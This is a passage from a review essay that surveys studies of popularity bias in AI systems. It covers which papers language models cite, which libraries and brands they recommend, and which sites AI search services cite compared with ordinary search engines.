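The comparison with experts is the weakest part of the study. One person completed 41 of the 53 human prompts and would have seen each paper about ten times. The experts' choices on one half of the prompts didn't predict their choices on the other half, even though every prompt had the same broad topic, knowledge distillation or model compression, and we might expect a careful reader to keep choosing the papers most central to it. The main expert may have varied the selection to avoid repetition, or lost interest after reading hundreds of abstracts, whereas each prompt was new to the model.

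Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any consistent preference among the experts was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's. They describe this as a sensitivity bound, not a formal confidence limit, and it doesn't explain why the experts were so inconsistent. The study is therefore strong evidence that models concentrate their citations and agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that they do so more than scientists do when writing real papers.

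### Reputation or a shared taste in abstracts

The citations were concentrated even though the prompts contained no information about which papers were popular. This has at least two possible explanations.

The first possible explanation is that the models learned the papers' reputations during training. Their training text probably included many papers that cite and praise certain ideas, so a model may be more likely to cite a paper whose abstract discusses those ideas, even without the author's name. In that case, the models still favor ideas because they are popular, and hiding citation counts doesn't prevent this.

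The other is that the models prefer the same kinds of abstract. They tended to favour papers about general methods over papers about particular applications. For example, *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* was among the most favoured papers, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the least. Favouring general methods may be sensible for a broad review. It would also favour a little-known paper on a general method over a well-known paper on an application.

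The researchers ruled out the simplest form of memory, in which a model recognises a paper by its exact wording. They had the models rewrite all the titles and abstracts, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini. Four of the rewritten versions changed nearly all the wording but kept the meaning. With these, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00, after correction for noise.

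In another test, the researchers paired each title and abstract with a different invented author and year. GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text almost completely, and the invented authors and years accounted for about 5% of the variation. Most of that 5% came from the surname, even though the researchers had assigned it at random.

A model could still recognise a famous idea in new words, so these tests can't separate absorbed reputation from taste.

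### When model-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues also tested what happens when the models' own papers compete for citations. They ran eleven more rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models, leaving out the Claude models because they kept exceeding the ten-citation limit. The 120 papers written in each round joined the pool for the next, so by the end the pool held 1,440 papers, including the 120 originals. Each prompt still contained 30 papers drawn at random.

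When there are more papers than citations, even random choice leaves many papers uncited. Under random choice, the share of citations going to the top tenth of papers rose to 29.1% by the last round. The eight models' shares were 31.1% to 40.3%, or 2 to 11 percentage points above this baseline. In the first round, the same models were about 9 to 15 points above that round's baseline.

One result suggests that the models' preference for an original paper grew stronger over successive rounds. At first, they cited it 33% of the times it appeared. By the last round, the rate averaged 63% and reached 92% for the most extreme model. Random choice would have kept it near 32%.

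But a fixed preference can produce such a rise. Suppose a model picks one paper out of three and always gives an original paper three times the weight of a generated one. If all three papers are original, each has a one-in-three chance. If only one is original, its chance rises to 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%, because the other two papers carry less weight.

Within individual rounds, some prompts happened to contain more original papers than others, and models were less likely to cite any given original when the prompt contained more of them. In the model with the strongest effect, the likelihood fell by about three percentage points for each additional original. All eight models showed a drop, although for two of them it could have been chance.

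Competition among the originals probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The models cited papers from later rounds less often than those from the first generated round, so the originals also faced weaker competition from generated papers. The models became more likely to cite an original when it appeared, but originals appeared so rarely by the end that they received only 15.6% of all citations.

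Repeated use didn't strengthen the models' preference, but the design made that unlikely. The researchers never retrained the models, as happens in model collapse, and being cited didn't make a paper more likely to appear in later prompts. A search engine that ranks papers by citations would add that second kind of feedback.

The extra rounds also provide some evidence about why the models prefer the same papers. The correlation between different models' citation rates was 0.68 for the original papers but only 0.20 for the generated ones. This could be because the models had absorbed the original papers' reputations, while newly generated papers have none. But the generated papers may also have differed less in the qualities that all the models respond to.

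### Showing authors, venues and citation counts

Search tools often show a paper's reputation alongside its abstract. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information affects what models recommend. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer-science topics. For each question, they gave eight models ten papers and asked each model to recommend the one that best addressed it.

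Each record included the paper's title, abstract, venue, year and citation count, and the authors' names, institutions and h-indices. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) The researchers tested three versions of the records, keeping the titles and abstracts the same. The first used the real details, the second swapped details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, and the third gave middle-ranking papers inflated details. The table shows how the recommendations were distributed by the papers' real standing.

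| Real standing | Share of candidates | Real details | Inflated details | Swapped details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 52.1% | 49.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 22.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 20.2% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 18.3% |

High-ranking papers lost well over a third of their recommendations when they appeared with low-ranking papers' details, which is good causal evidence that visible reputation affects the choice. But the models still recommended them slightly more often than their share of the candidates would predict, so the models were also responding to the text. Inflating the details of middle-ranking papers had much less effect and raised their share of recommendations by only two points.

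Jinadu and colleagues instead emphasise that 39.2% of individual recommendations changed after the swap. This figure probably overstates the effect of reputation. At the default settings the models used, the same prompt can produce different answers, so some recommendations would have changed anyway. The inflated version was open to the same random variation and changed 21.7% of recommendations, so random variation probably can't explain much more than that. This leaves at least 17 percentage points or so for the swap.

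The changes also did not consistently favor papers with higher reputation scores. After the swap, only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher overall score, compared with 68.2% in the inflated version. The researchers attribute the lower figure to swapping so many details at once, which scattered the choices across the list.

To find out which details mattered most, the researchers paired one paper's text with each candidate's details in turn, using three small open models. Venue had the largest weight in the resulting score (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19) and the citation count (0.14). Institution hardly mattered (0.03). If the same is true of larger models, a paper's venue affects its chances of being chosen more than its citation count does.

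Using this information may be reasonable. The venue can be evidence of quality, because reviewers at a good conference have usually read the whole paper, while the model sees only its abstract. Jinadu and colleagues count the changes as bias because they asked the model which paper best addressed the question and didn't ask for prestigious work. Their experiment can't show how much weight the model should have given the venue.

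The strongest models changed their recommendations least. After the swap, GPT-5.4 changed 22.4% of its choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 24.8% and Gemini 3 Flash changed 26.9%. The five small open models changed between 33.2% and 63.2%. All three stronger models answered without extended reasoning, and turning it on might have altered the result.

Changes after the swap fell from 44.2% to 31.4% across all eight models when they were told to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract. A milder instruction to ignore fame, institutions and citation counts reduced changes in most of the open models but raised them slightly in the three stronger ones. The increase was statistically significant for those three combined, but not for any one of them.

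The stronger instruction changed the models' explanations more than it changed their choices. The share of explanations that mentioned reputation fell from 31.6% to 7.6%. Someone who checked only the explanations would think the instruction had worked much better than it had.

### What scientists who use language models cite

Scientists can reject a model's suggestions or look for other papers themselves, so a biased model may not make citations in the published literature more concentrated. Kusumegi and colleagues (2026) studied scientists' behavior using 2.1 million preprints and records of 246 million visits to scientific documents. Scientists who had started using language models to draft papers read and cited more varied work than others did, including books and newer, less-cited documents.

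The experiments with references from memory would suggest the opposite. People who adopted language models may already have had different reading habits, or they may have used AI search instead of asking a model to recall references. The models may also have made it easier for them to read papers outside their own field.

The evidence about science as a whole is conflicting. Alemohammad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues that linked AI tools to a narrower collective focus in science. The two findings could both be true if each scientist now cites a wider range of work but different scientists' choices have become more alike, as with the readers who all added the same bestseller.

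## Which products and software models recommend

A scientist who gets a list of references from a model still decides which to cite. Programmers often leave more to the model, because they now hand whole tasks to *coding agents*, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. When an agent picks a component, the program then depends on it, and perhaps nobody considers an alternative. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Shoppers still make their own purchases but may never consider a brand the model leaves out.

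### The libraries and languages models choose

Programmers usually rely on *libraries*, collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested which Python libraries eight models use when the prompt doesn't name one. The models, all released by the end of 2024, wrote three answers to each of 525 programming tasks.

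Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although thousands are in wide use. The reference solutions to the same tasks used 34, so the small number probably reflects the tasks more than the models, though Twist and colleagues see it as a lack of diversity.

The evidence that models overuse particular libraries is better. The three libraries that all eight models used most were NumPy (for numerical work), pandas (for tables) and Matplotlib (for charts). In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, the reference solution did not. NumPy wasn't necessarily the wrong choice in those cases, since most tasks have several good solutions.

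The models also favoured older libraries. They used pandas in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative whose GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) were growing twice as fast. When asked to start a web server, they used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%. But they did not always favour the library with more stars. For splitting work across several computers, they used Dask in 52% of answers, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%, although Ray and Celery both had more stars.

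GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared 51 toolkits for building agents. MetaGPT came second in stars but had only 42,000 downloads a month, while Anthropic's toolkit had 103.8 million downloads with about a twentieth as many stars.

Twist and colleagues also asked the models to start five projects that the researchers considered poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must react very fast. Python programs usually run more slowly than programs in C++ or Rust. Each model answered 100 times per project. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and none of the 4,000 answers used Rust. For the trading platform, GPT-4o mini always chose Python, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose Java 63% of the time and C++ 30%.

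When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the models often ranked other languages above Python. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. This is stronger evidence of a habit than the use of Python alone, because it compares the models' choices with their own advice. The mismatch may not reflect habit, though, because the prompt asked for "the initial code", and a programmer might also write a first draft in Python before building the real system in something faster.

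Amplifying, a commercial firm, has tested newer models. It asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended questions that named no tools. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, Claude Code picked GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 answers about automatic testing and release, and Stripe in 64 of 70 about payments. In Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which covers Claude Fable, both shares were 100%.

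These picks are extremely concentrated, but Fable didn't always favour the established product. It never chose LaunchDarkly, the incumbent in its category, as its main pick. Overall, it most often chose to write the code itself, doing so in 21.4% of cases. In 13 of the 20 categories, the top pick changed with the project's other technology. Differences between projects may therefore limit concentration, much as the variety of queries seems to have done for search engines.

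### How well models write rare languages

A model can also favour popular programming languages by writing better code in them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website that checks solutions automatically, and told them which of nine languages to use. The table shows how often three of the models solved a problem at the first attempt.

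| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% | 45.6% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.6% | 41.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.0% |
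| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

Success doesn't fall steadily as languages get less popular. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better in Go than in JavaScript, which has nearly four times as many projects. It did much worse in Erlang and Racket, which have very little public code. Most of the failures there were compile errors, meaning the computer rejected the programs before running them.

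The relative gap between languages was much larger on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, but only 59% of the hard ones in Python and 5% in Erlang. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 Erlang problems. This may partly reflect a recurring formatting fault, since even a model that is weak in Erlang should solve a few easy problems.

Gu and colleagues also had coding agents build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, with six assigned combinations of *frameworks* (larger packages that provide a program's basic structure). Established combinations usually worked within three attempts, while some others needed more than five or never worked. One difficult combination used FastAPI, which has slightly more GitHub stars than Django, one of the successful frameworks, so low popularity can't fully explain the difficulty.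 Models may also do worse with newer tools because people have had less time to write about them.

Gu and colleagues conclude that models amplify existing differences in popularity, but elsewhere they say that separating an effect of AI from differences that already existed remains "an open empirical question". The second statement is right, because Erlang programmers have always had fewer tutorials and libraries than Python programmers, and the experiments don't measure how large that disadvantage was without AI or which languages people chose afterwards.

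The mechanism is still plausible. If AI doubles the output of Python programmers but raises that of Erlang programmers by only 10%, Erlang becomes less attractive relative to Python, even though both groups produce more.

Models have improved a great deal since these tests. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, describe the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications that imitate programs such as Photoshop and Word. Its developers and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of Rust in 12 days in autumn 2026, and at least 61% of the recorded changes credit an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. According to the suite's own roadmaps, the typical application is only 50% ready for real work. The suite isn't evidence that the models would have chosen Rust themselves, but it makes difficulty with Rust a much weaker reason for a model to avoid it. Erlang and Racket may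 still be hard for models because there is much less code to learn from.

### When the popular choice is the better one

A library, like an app, can get better when it is popular, because popularity brings better documentation, more bug reports and more programmers who can maintain code that uses it. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that familiar tools often produce more reliable code that works well with other software.

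Another reason to choose a popular tool is that the model may be better at using it. If DeepSeek-V3 writes working Python 80% of the time and working Erlang 24% of the time, a beginner who can't repair the code is probably better off with Python, even for a job that suits Erlang. That advantage comes largely from the amount of Python code that already exists, so a new language could struggle to catch up even if it were better in every other respect.

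But these reasons don't justify every popular choice. Good documentation won't make Python fast enough for a trading platform, and DeepSeek-V3's success rate was less than nine percentage points lower in Rust than in Python. Researchers could measure how much weight models give popularity itself by offering them pairs of libraries that are equally good and equally well documented but not equally well known. Neither Twist and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues did this.

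### What programmers use in practice

Coding agents working on real projects use many more libraries than the models did in the 525 tasks. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to 1,832 GitHub projects and found that the agents' code imported 3,988 different external libraries. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents choose more broadly because they can see the whole project and have more autonomy.

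However, the agents did not make most of those choices themselves. Only 1.3% of the proposed changes added a new library to the project's official list of requirements. An agent editing a program built on an obscure library will normally keep using that library, even if it would have picked another for a new program. The comparison is also uneven because these projects covered four groups of languages, while the earlier tasks used only Python.

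Agents can use many different libraries and still rely heavily on a few. React, a library for building web pages, appeared in 1,013 of the 2,847 TypeScript and JavaScript changes that imported any external library, or 36%. The new requirements agents added were more varied, with 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 additions, but much of that variety came from a few changes that set up new projects. Without a matching set of changes by human programmers, it's hard to say whether agents concentrate their choices more than people do.

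Individual programmers seem to use more languages after they adopt an agent. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month a developer first visibly used Claude Code, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5 on average, from a baseline of 0.9, which is below one because it includes months with no public work. The increase shrank to 1.2 a month later and 0.7 after two, and faded towards zero later in the year.

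Developers also did far more work that month, which would involve more languages. The number of languages still rose by 1.7 when Quispe and Xu left out every change that credited Claude, so the agent's own output doesn't explain the whole increase. They don't claim that Claude Code caused the rise, because a developer might install it in order to start a project in an unfamiliar language.

The study measures how many programming languages each person uses, so it doesn't show whether work became more concentrated on popular languages. That number would rise if specialists in rare languages all added Python, which would widen Python's lead, but also if Python programmers added Rust and Erlang, which would narrow it.

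Data on new software have a similar limitation. Malo and colleagues counted new packages in the public registries where programmers publish libraries. On PyPI, the registry for Python, the number of new packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT's release, 1% after it, and 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the rates for the same periods were 39%, 19% and 123%.

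The surge in Rust packages doesn't fit well with the idea that AI drives everyone to Python. But its timing doesn't establish that agents caused it, and changes in spam or registry rules could also affect the counts. New packages reduce concentration only if people use them. In *ADK Arena*'s comparison of 51 agent toolkits, the top five received over 93% of downloads, and adding fifty toolkits that nobody uses wouldn't change that share.

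Malo and colleagues also have some data on use from Homebrew, an installer for Mac software. Annual installs of Postman, a commercial tool for testing how programs communicate, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Its open-source rival Bruno went from almost none to 75,820. But AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to the note-taking app Notion, reached only 2.4% of Notion's installs. The figures don't show whether AI contributed to any of these changes.

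### Known and unknown brands with equal specifications

Brand experiments come closer to separating popularity from quality, because researchers can invent the products. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. The same happened with charging cables, where the real brand was Anker, and batteries, where it was Duracell.

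The listings stated equal quality, but the models may have drawn on information about CeraVe beyond its name, including what dermatologists and customers say about it. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of this information from that of familiarity. A shopper who sees two identical listings might also sensibly choose the brand they have heard of. Because every rival was invented, the experiment doesn't show whether models favour a very famous brand over a slightly less famous one.

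The preference was often easy to overcome. In direct comparisons, the models chose the invented brand about 97% of the time when its specifications were clearly better. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time with any one of these small advantages:

- a rating 0.075 stars higher
- a price 7.3% lower
- 1.6 times as many reviews

The models behind these averages differed widely. With an advantage of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger rating advantages alone raised Claude's figure to at most about 42.5%.

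The result for reviews is especially relevant because the number of reviews is a measure of popularity. More reviews make an average rating more reliable, but the gain is tiny when there are already thousands. If individual ratings are independent and typically vary by about one star, the standard error of the average is 0.014 stars with 5,000 reviews and 0.011 with 8,000. Yet going from 5,000 to 8,000 reviews influenced the models about as much as a rating 0.075 stars higher. This suggests that the models respond to popularity much more than the added reliability justifies. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model could treat the extra reviews as a sign of higher sales, and sales as a sign of quality.

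Chu and Hou also report that brand accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82.4% for the specifications. Those percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied the specifications. Excellent products came first and poor ones last, whatever their brand. Among products of medium quality, real brands ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average and invented ones 5.6. Brand may therefore account for much more than 1.2% of the variation when real competitors have similar ratings and prices.

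Advertising claims also changed the outcome when the specifications were equal. The invented brand won 73% of comparisons when its description mentioned dermatologists and a fabricated clinical trial. It won 51% when the description said that the product was trending, had thousands of positive reviews and had helped 92% of users. It won only 10% to 13% when the description used limited stock or similar sales pressure. Claude again differed from the others, choosing the brand in 7% of comparisons with the popularity claim, against 69% for GPT-4o mini and 81% for Gemini.

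The clinical claim worked best when few brands made it. Chu and Hou again used lists of ten and varied how many of the nine invented brands made the claim.

| Invented brands making the claim | Trials in which models recommended the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

When all the challengers made the same claim, it no longer distinguished them from each other, and the models mostly went back to recommending the established brand. In 1,414 trials, the models never recommended a challenger that made no claim when others did. If small companies all copy the same marketing advice, models may recommend the established brand almost as often as before.

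### Which brands models name without a list

Shoppers usually ask for a product without giving the model ten listings. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five product categories. The models couldn't search the web, and each answered 40 times per category.

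For cordless drills, all 240 lists named the same five brands: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Each list had only five places, so no other brand appeared, and the selection was as concentrated as the format allowed. The order favoured DeWalt.

The models tended to recommend more expensive brands, such as Milwaukee and Patagonia, over some of the best-known ones. They never named Craftsman or Black+Decker drills, or hiking jackets from L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer. People who write about drills online may be more demanding than the average buyer, which would give professional brands a larger share of the mentions in training text than of the drills people own.

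Malthouse and colleagues found little relationship between the models' recommendations and a market-research measure of how prominent each brand is among consumers. They conclude that the evidence of popularity bias is limited. But the number of Google searches for a brand together with the product predicted the brand's place in the models' lists fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63 after they rescaled both measures. Online discussion, news coverage, advertising and Wikipedia views also correlated positively with a brand's place in the lists.

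Search interest is also a kind of popularity, so the conclusion depends on the kind of popularity. The models favoured brands that people look up when they want that particular product. Such searches may be a better guide to quality than general fame. The study didn't measure quality, so it can't show whether the models gave those brands too much weight. It also doesn't show that search interest caused the recommendations.

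More detailed prompts brought back some of the missing brands. When the prompts described a particular user, such as someone who learns from YouTube tutorials and builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists. L.L.Bean appeared in only 5%, even though one prompt described a teacher who wanted a tough, affordable jacket for school trips. When the prompts used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% for Craftsman and 89% for L.L.Bean. The models could connect both brands with those descriptions, but a shopper who just asks for a hiking jacket is unlikely to hear about L.L.Bean.

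## What audits of AI search services show

The models that left out L.L.Bean couldn't search the web. An AI search service can, so it might find things that a model wouldn't name from memory. Researchers audit these services by sending them thousands of queries and comparing the sites they cite with those an ordinary search engine lists. Most of these audits found that AI search cites less visited sites than ordinary search engines list, which is strong evidence against the claim that AI always favours what is already popular.

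### Less visited sites

Several audits measure a site's popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular sites, with the most popular at rank 1. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* to compare three Google products on 7 and 8 December 2025. They sent 11,500 queries and recorded the first page of ordinary results, the AI Overview above them and the answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search turned on. The table covers the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources.

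| | Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | First-listed sources from those sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 32.6% |

AI Overviews hardly differed from ordinary results across all sources, but the difference was much larger for the source listed first. This matters because an AI Overview shows only three sources unless the user clicks for more.

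Part of Gemini's gap comes from publishers blocking it, not from a preference for small sites. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, because they use a setting that tells Google to keep their pages out of Gemini. That setting doesn't apply to AI Overviews, but AI Overviews also cited such sites less than ordinary search did. When Grossman and colleagues accounted for blocking and the type of site, both AI products still cited popular sites less often.

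*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI services with Google and Bing. Most of its 55,936 queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The table shows the median popularity rank of the sites each service cited.

| Service | Median rank of cited sites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
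| Google (ordinary search) | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing (ordinary search) | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

All the AI services except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than Google did, but three of the six cited more popular sites than Bing did. Switching to Perplexity would therefore lead a Bing user to more popular sites and a Google user to less popular ones.

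*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), which covered 4,706 queries in September 2025, also found that OpenAI's models were an exception. Among cited sites in Tranco's top million, the median rank was 2,352 for ordinary Google search, 5,647 for Perplexity's Sonar and 1,124 for GPT-4o when it could choose whether to search. GPT-4o seldom searched and averaged less than one link per answer. A larger share of its cited sites came from outside the top million (19%, against 11% for Google), so its sources included both more famous sites and more very obscure ones.

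AI search seems to spread citations more evenly across sites, as well as citing less popular ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the five most cited sites received 20.0% of the citations in AI Overviews and 47.0% of the links on the same results pages. The data came from 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. The difference between AI Overviews and the ordinary list of results is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The pages averaged about 32 links each, far more than the usual ten results, so the count probably included extras such as video boxes, which tend to link to a few large platforms. Zhang and colleagues also found a lower Gini coefficient for all six AI services than for Google or Bing, though some of those differences could be due to chance.

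Individual users may nevertheless see fewer sites. The AI services in Zhang and colleagues' audit cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search. Recommender systems can give each person more variety while making everyone's combined choices more concentrated. AI search may do the reverse, showing each person fewer sources but showing different sources to different people. Some of that variation is random. When Grossman and colleagues repeated queries under the same conditions, AI Overviews changed more of their sources than ordinary search did.

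### An audit that found the opposite

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites significantly more often than ordinary results did, and to less popular sites less often. They collected 2.8 million results in 2024 and 2025 by running real English-language queries from up to 243 countries.

Differences in method could explain the conflict. Aral and colleagues used Cisco's popularity ranking instead of Tranco's and searched from all over the world, while Grossman and colleagues simulated a phone in New Jersey. The disputed difference is also small enough that a different ranking or set of countries could easily reverse it. AI Overviews took 1.3 percentage points fewer of their sources from the top 1,000 sites in Grossman and colleagues' audit, and about four points fewer in Kirsten and colleagues'. Aral and colleagues studied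 only AI Overviews, so their result doesn't contradict the larger differences for Gemini or Copilot.

The results may also become outdated quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search.

Researchers also disagree about the quality of the cited sites, so it isn't clear whether less popular sources are better or worse. Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in AI Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73 out of 1, against 0.61 for the other links on the page. But their ratings covered only 60% of the AI citations and 49% of the other links, so the unrated sites could change the result. Aral and colleagues, using a different set of ratings, found that AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sites and more low-credibility ones. *Does the Citation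 Matter?* (2026) compared sources for 3,611 health questions and found that those in AI Overviews were more commercial and scored lower on four of six quality criteria.

### How much AI search relies on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good test of whether AI search favours famous sources, but its share depends on what researchers count. For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real Google queries to several services.

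| | Queries with a Wikipedia link | Average links per query | Encyclopedias' share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 81% | 9.3 | 11.0% |
| Perplexity's search with Grok | 58% | 5.7 | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 49% | 3.2 | 27.3% |
| AI Overviews | 28% | 4.0 | 10.3% |

Ordinary Google search links to Wikipedia for the largest share of queries, but encyclopedias make up a far larger share of GPT-4o-mini's citations than of the other services'. Both can be true because Google lists about nine pages per query, while GPT-4o-mini cites about three. If 81% of Google's result pages include one Wikipedia link each, Wikipedia gets about 9% of Google's links. One Wikipedia link in 49% of GPT-4o-mini's answers would alone make up 15% of its citations.

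The count per query measures how often a user has the chance to open Wikipedia, and the count per citation measures Wikipedia's share of all the citations. AI Overviews averaged few links per query partly because 42% of the queries produced no overview. The overviews that did appear averaged seven links.

The sites an audit counts and the queries it uses can change the results just as much. Zhang and colleagues report that Wikipedia made up nearly a third of the sites cited, but that figure includes only sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which mostly covers news. In Xu and colleagues' audit, where half the queries were about sport, Wikipedia received only 4.4% of the citations in AI Overviews.

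Which sources appear most influential also depends on whether sites are counted individually or grouped by type. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 query languages. But in the data for 57 brands in Poland, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, compared with 297 for Polish Wikipedia. To understand why a model describes it as it does, a company there might learn more from its reviews on recruitment sites than from its Wikipedia article.

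### Which sources the summaries use

Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked on a source within an AI summary in only 1% of visits. A citation may therefore bring a little-known site almost no readers, and the site's main influence is on what the summary says.

To measure that influence, Huang and colleagues split summaries into single factual statements. Software then estimated how likely each cited page was to support each statement. On average, a page cited in an AI Overview supported about 45% of the summary's statements. The table shows, in percentage points, how far different kinds of page were above or below the average for their own summary.

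| | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity's search with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Forums and social media | too few | −22.1 | too few |
| Pages under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Pages over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

AI Overviews thus cite forums such as Reddit, but their summaries match little of what the forums say, so the list of sources suggests more variety than the summaries contain.

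But some of this difference probably comes from the measure. Huang and colleagues divided each page into blocks of about 100 words and used the block that best matched each statement, which gives long pages more chances to match. In a smaller sample, when they averaged over the blocks instead, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. Forum posts are often short and Wikipedia articles long, so the same problem may affect the results for those sources.

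A page also scores well if it states the same facts as the other pages, even if the model took nothing from it. The results could therefore mean that the models favour Wikipedia, or that they favour widely repeated facts, which Wikipedia tends to contain. Either preference would give the forums less influence, which would not necessarily be a mistake, since a Reddit thread may contain one useful experience among many jokes.

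The summaries also contained fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. If the evidence is weak or disputed, leaving out such words could make a common claim sound more certain than it is.

However, Huang and colleagues compared the summaries with answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from memory, not with the cited pages, so the drop doesn't show that AI search removes doubts expressed in its sources. Looking up a date, for example, reduces the need for a word like "perhaps". AI Overviews also come from a different model and appeared for only some of the queries, so the 40% drop between GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without search is better evidence of the effect of search. Huang and colleagues report that search preserved the language of confidence, but words such as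 "always" and "definitely" also became rarer, by 30% in GPT-4o-mini and 50% in AI Overviews, so the answers became plainer overall and only somewhat more assertive.

### Many sites can repeat one claim

A site that hardly anyone visits can still repeat the most popular claim on the web. Suppose an ordinary search for the best note-taking app lists three famous magazines, which recommend apps A, B and C. An AI service cites eight obscure blogs, all of which recommend A. The AI service uses more sources, and less famous ones, but its answer is more concentrated on the app that was already most popular. The blogs may have copied one of the magazines, and a language model may have written some of them.

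Counting sites therefore can't show whether AI search amplifies popular claims. Researchers have to compare what the answers say.

Kirsten and colleagues used software to list the main ideas in the different services' answers to a query and calculate what share of them each answer included. On average, 53% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top ten results, but searching more widely didn't bring in more ideas. The AI services included 71% to 78% of the ideas, while the titles and short extracts in Google's ten results included 78%. On the queries where the services agreed least, many of them vague or ambiguous, the figures were 67% for ordinary search, 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for GPT-4o.

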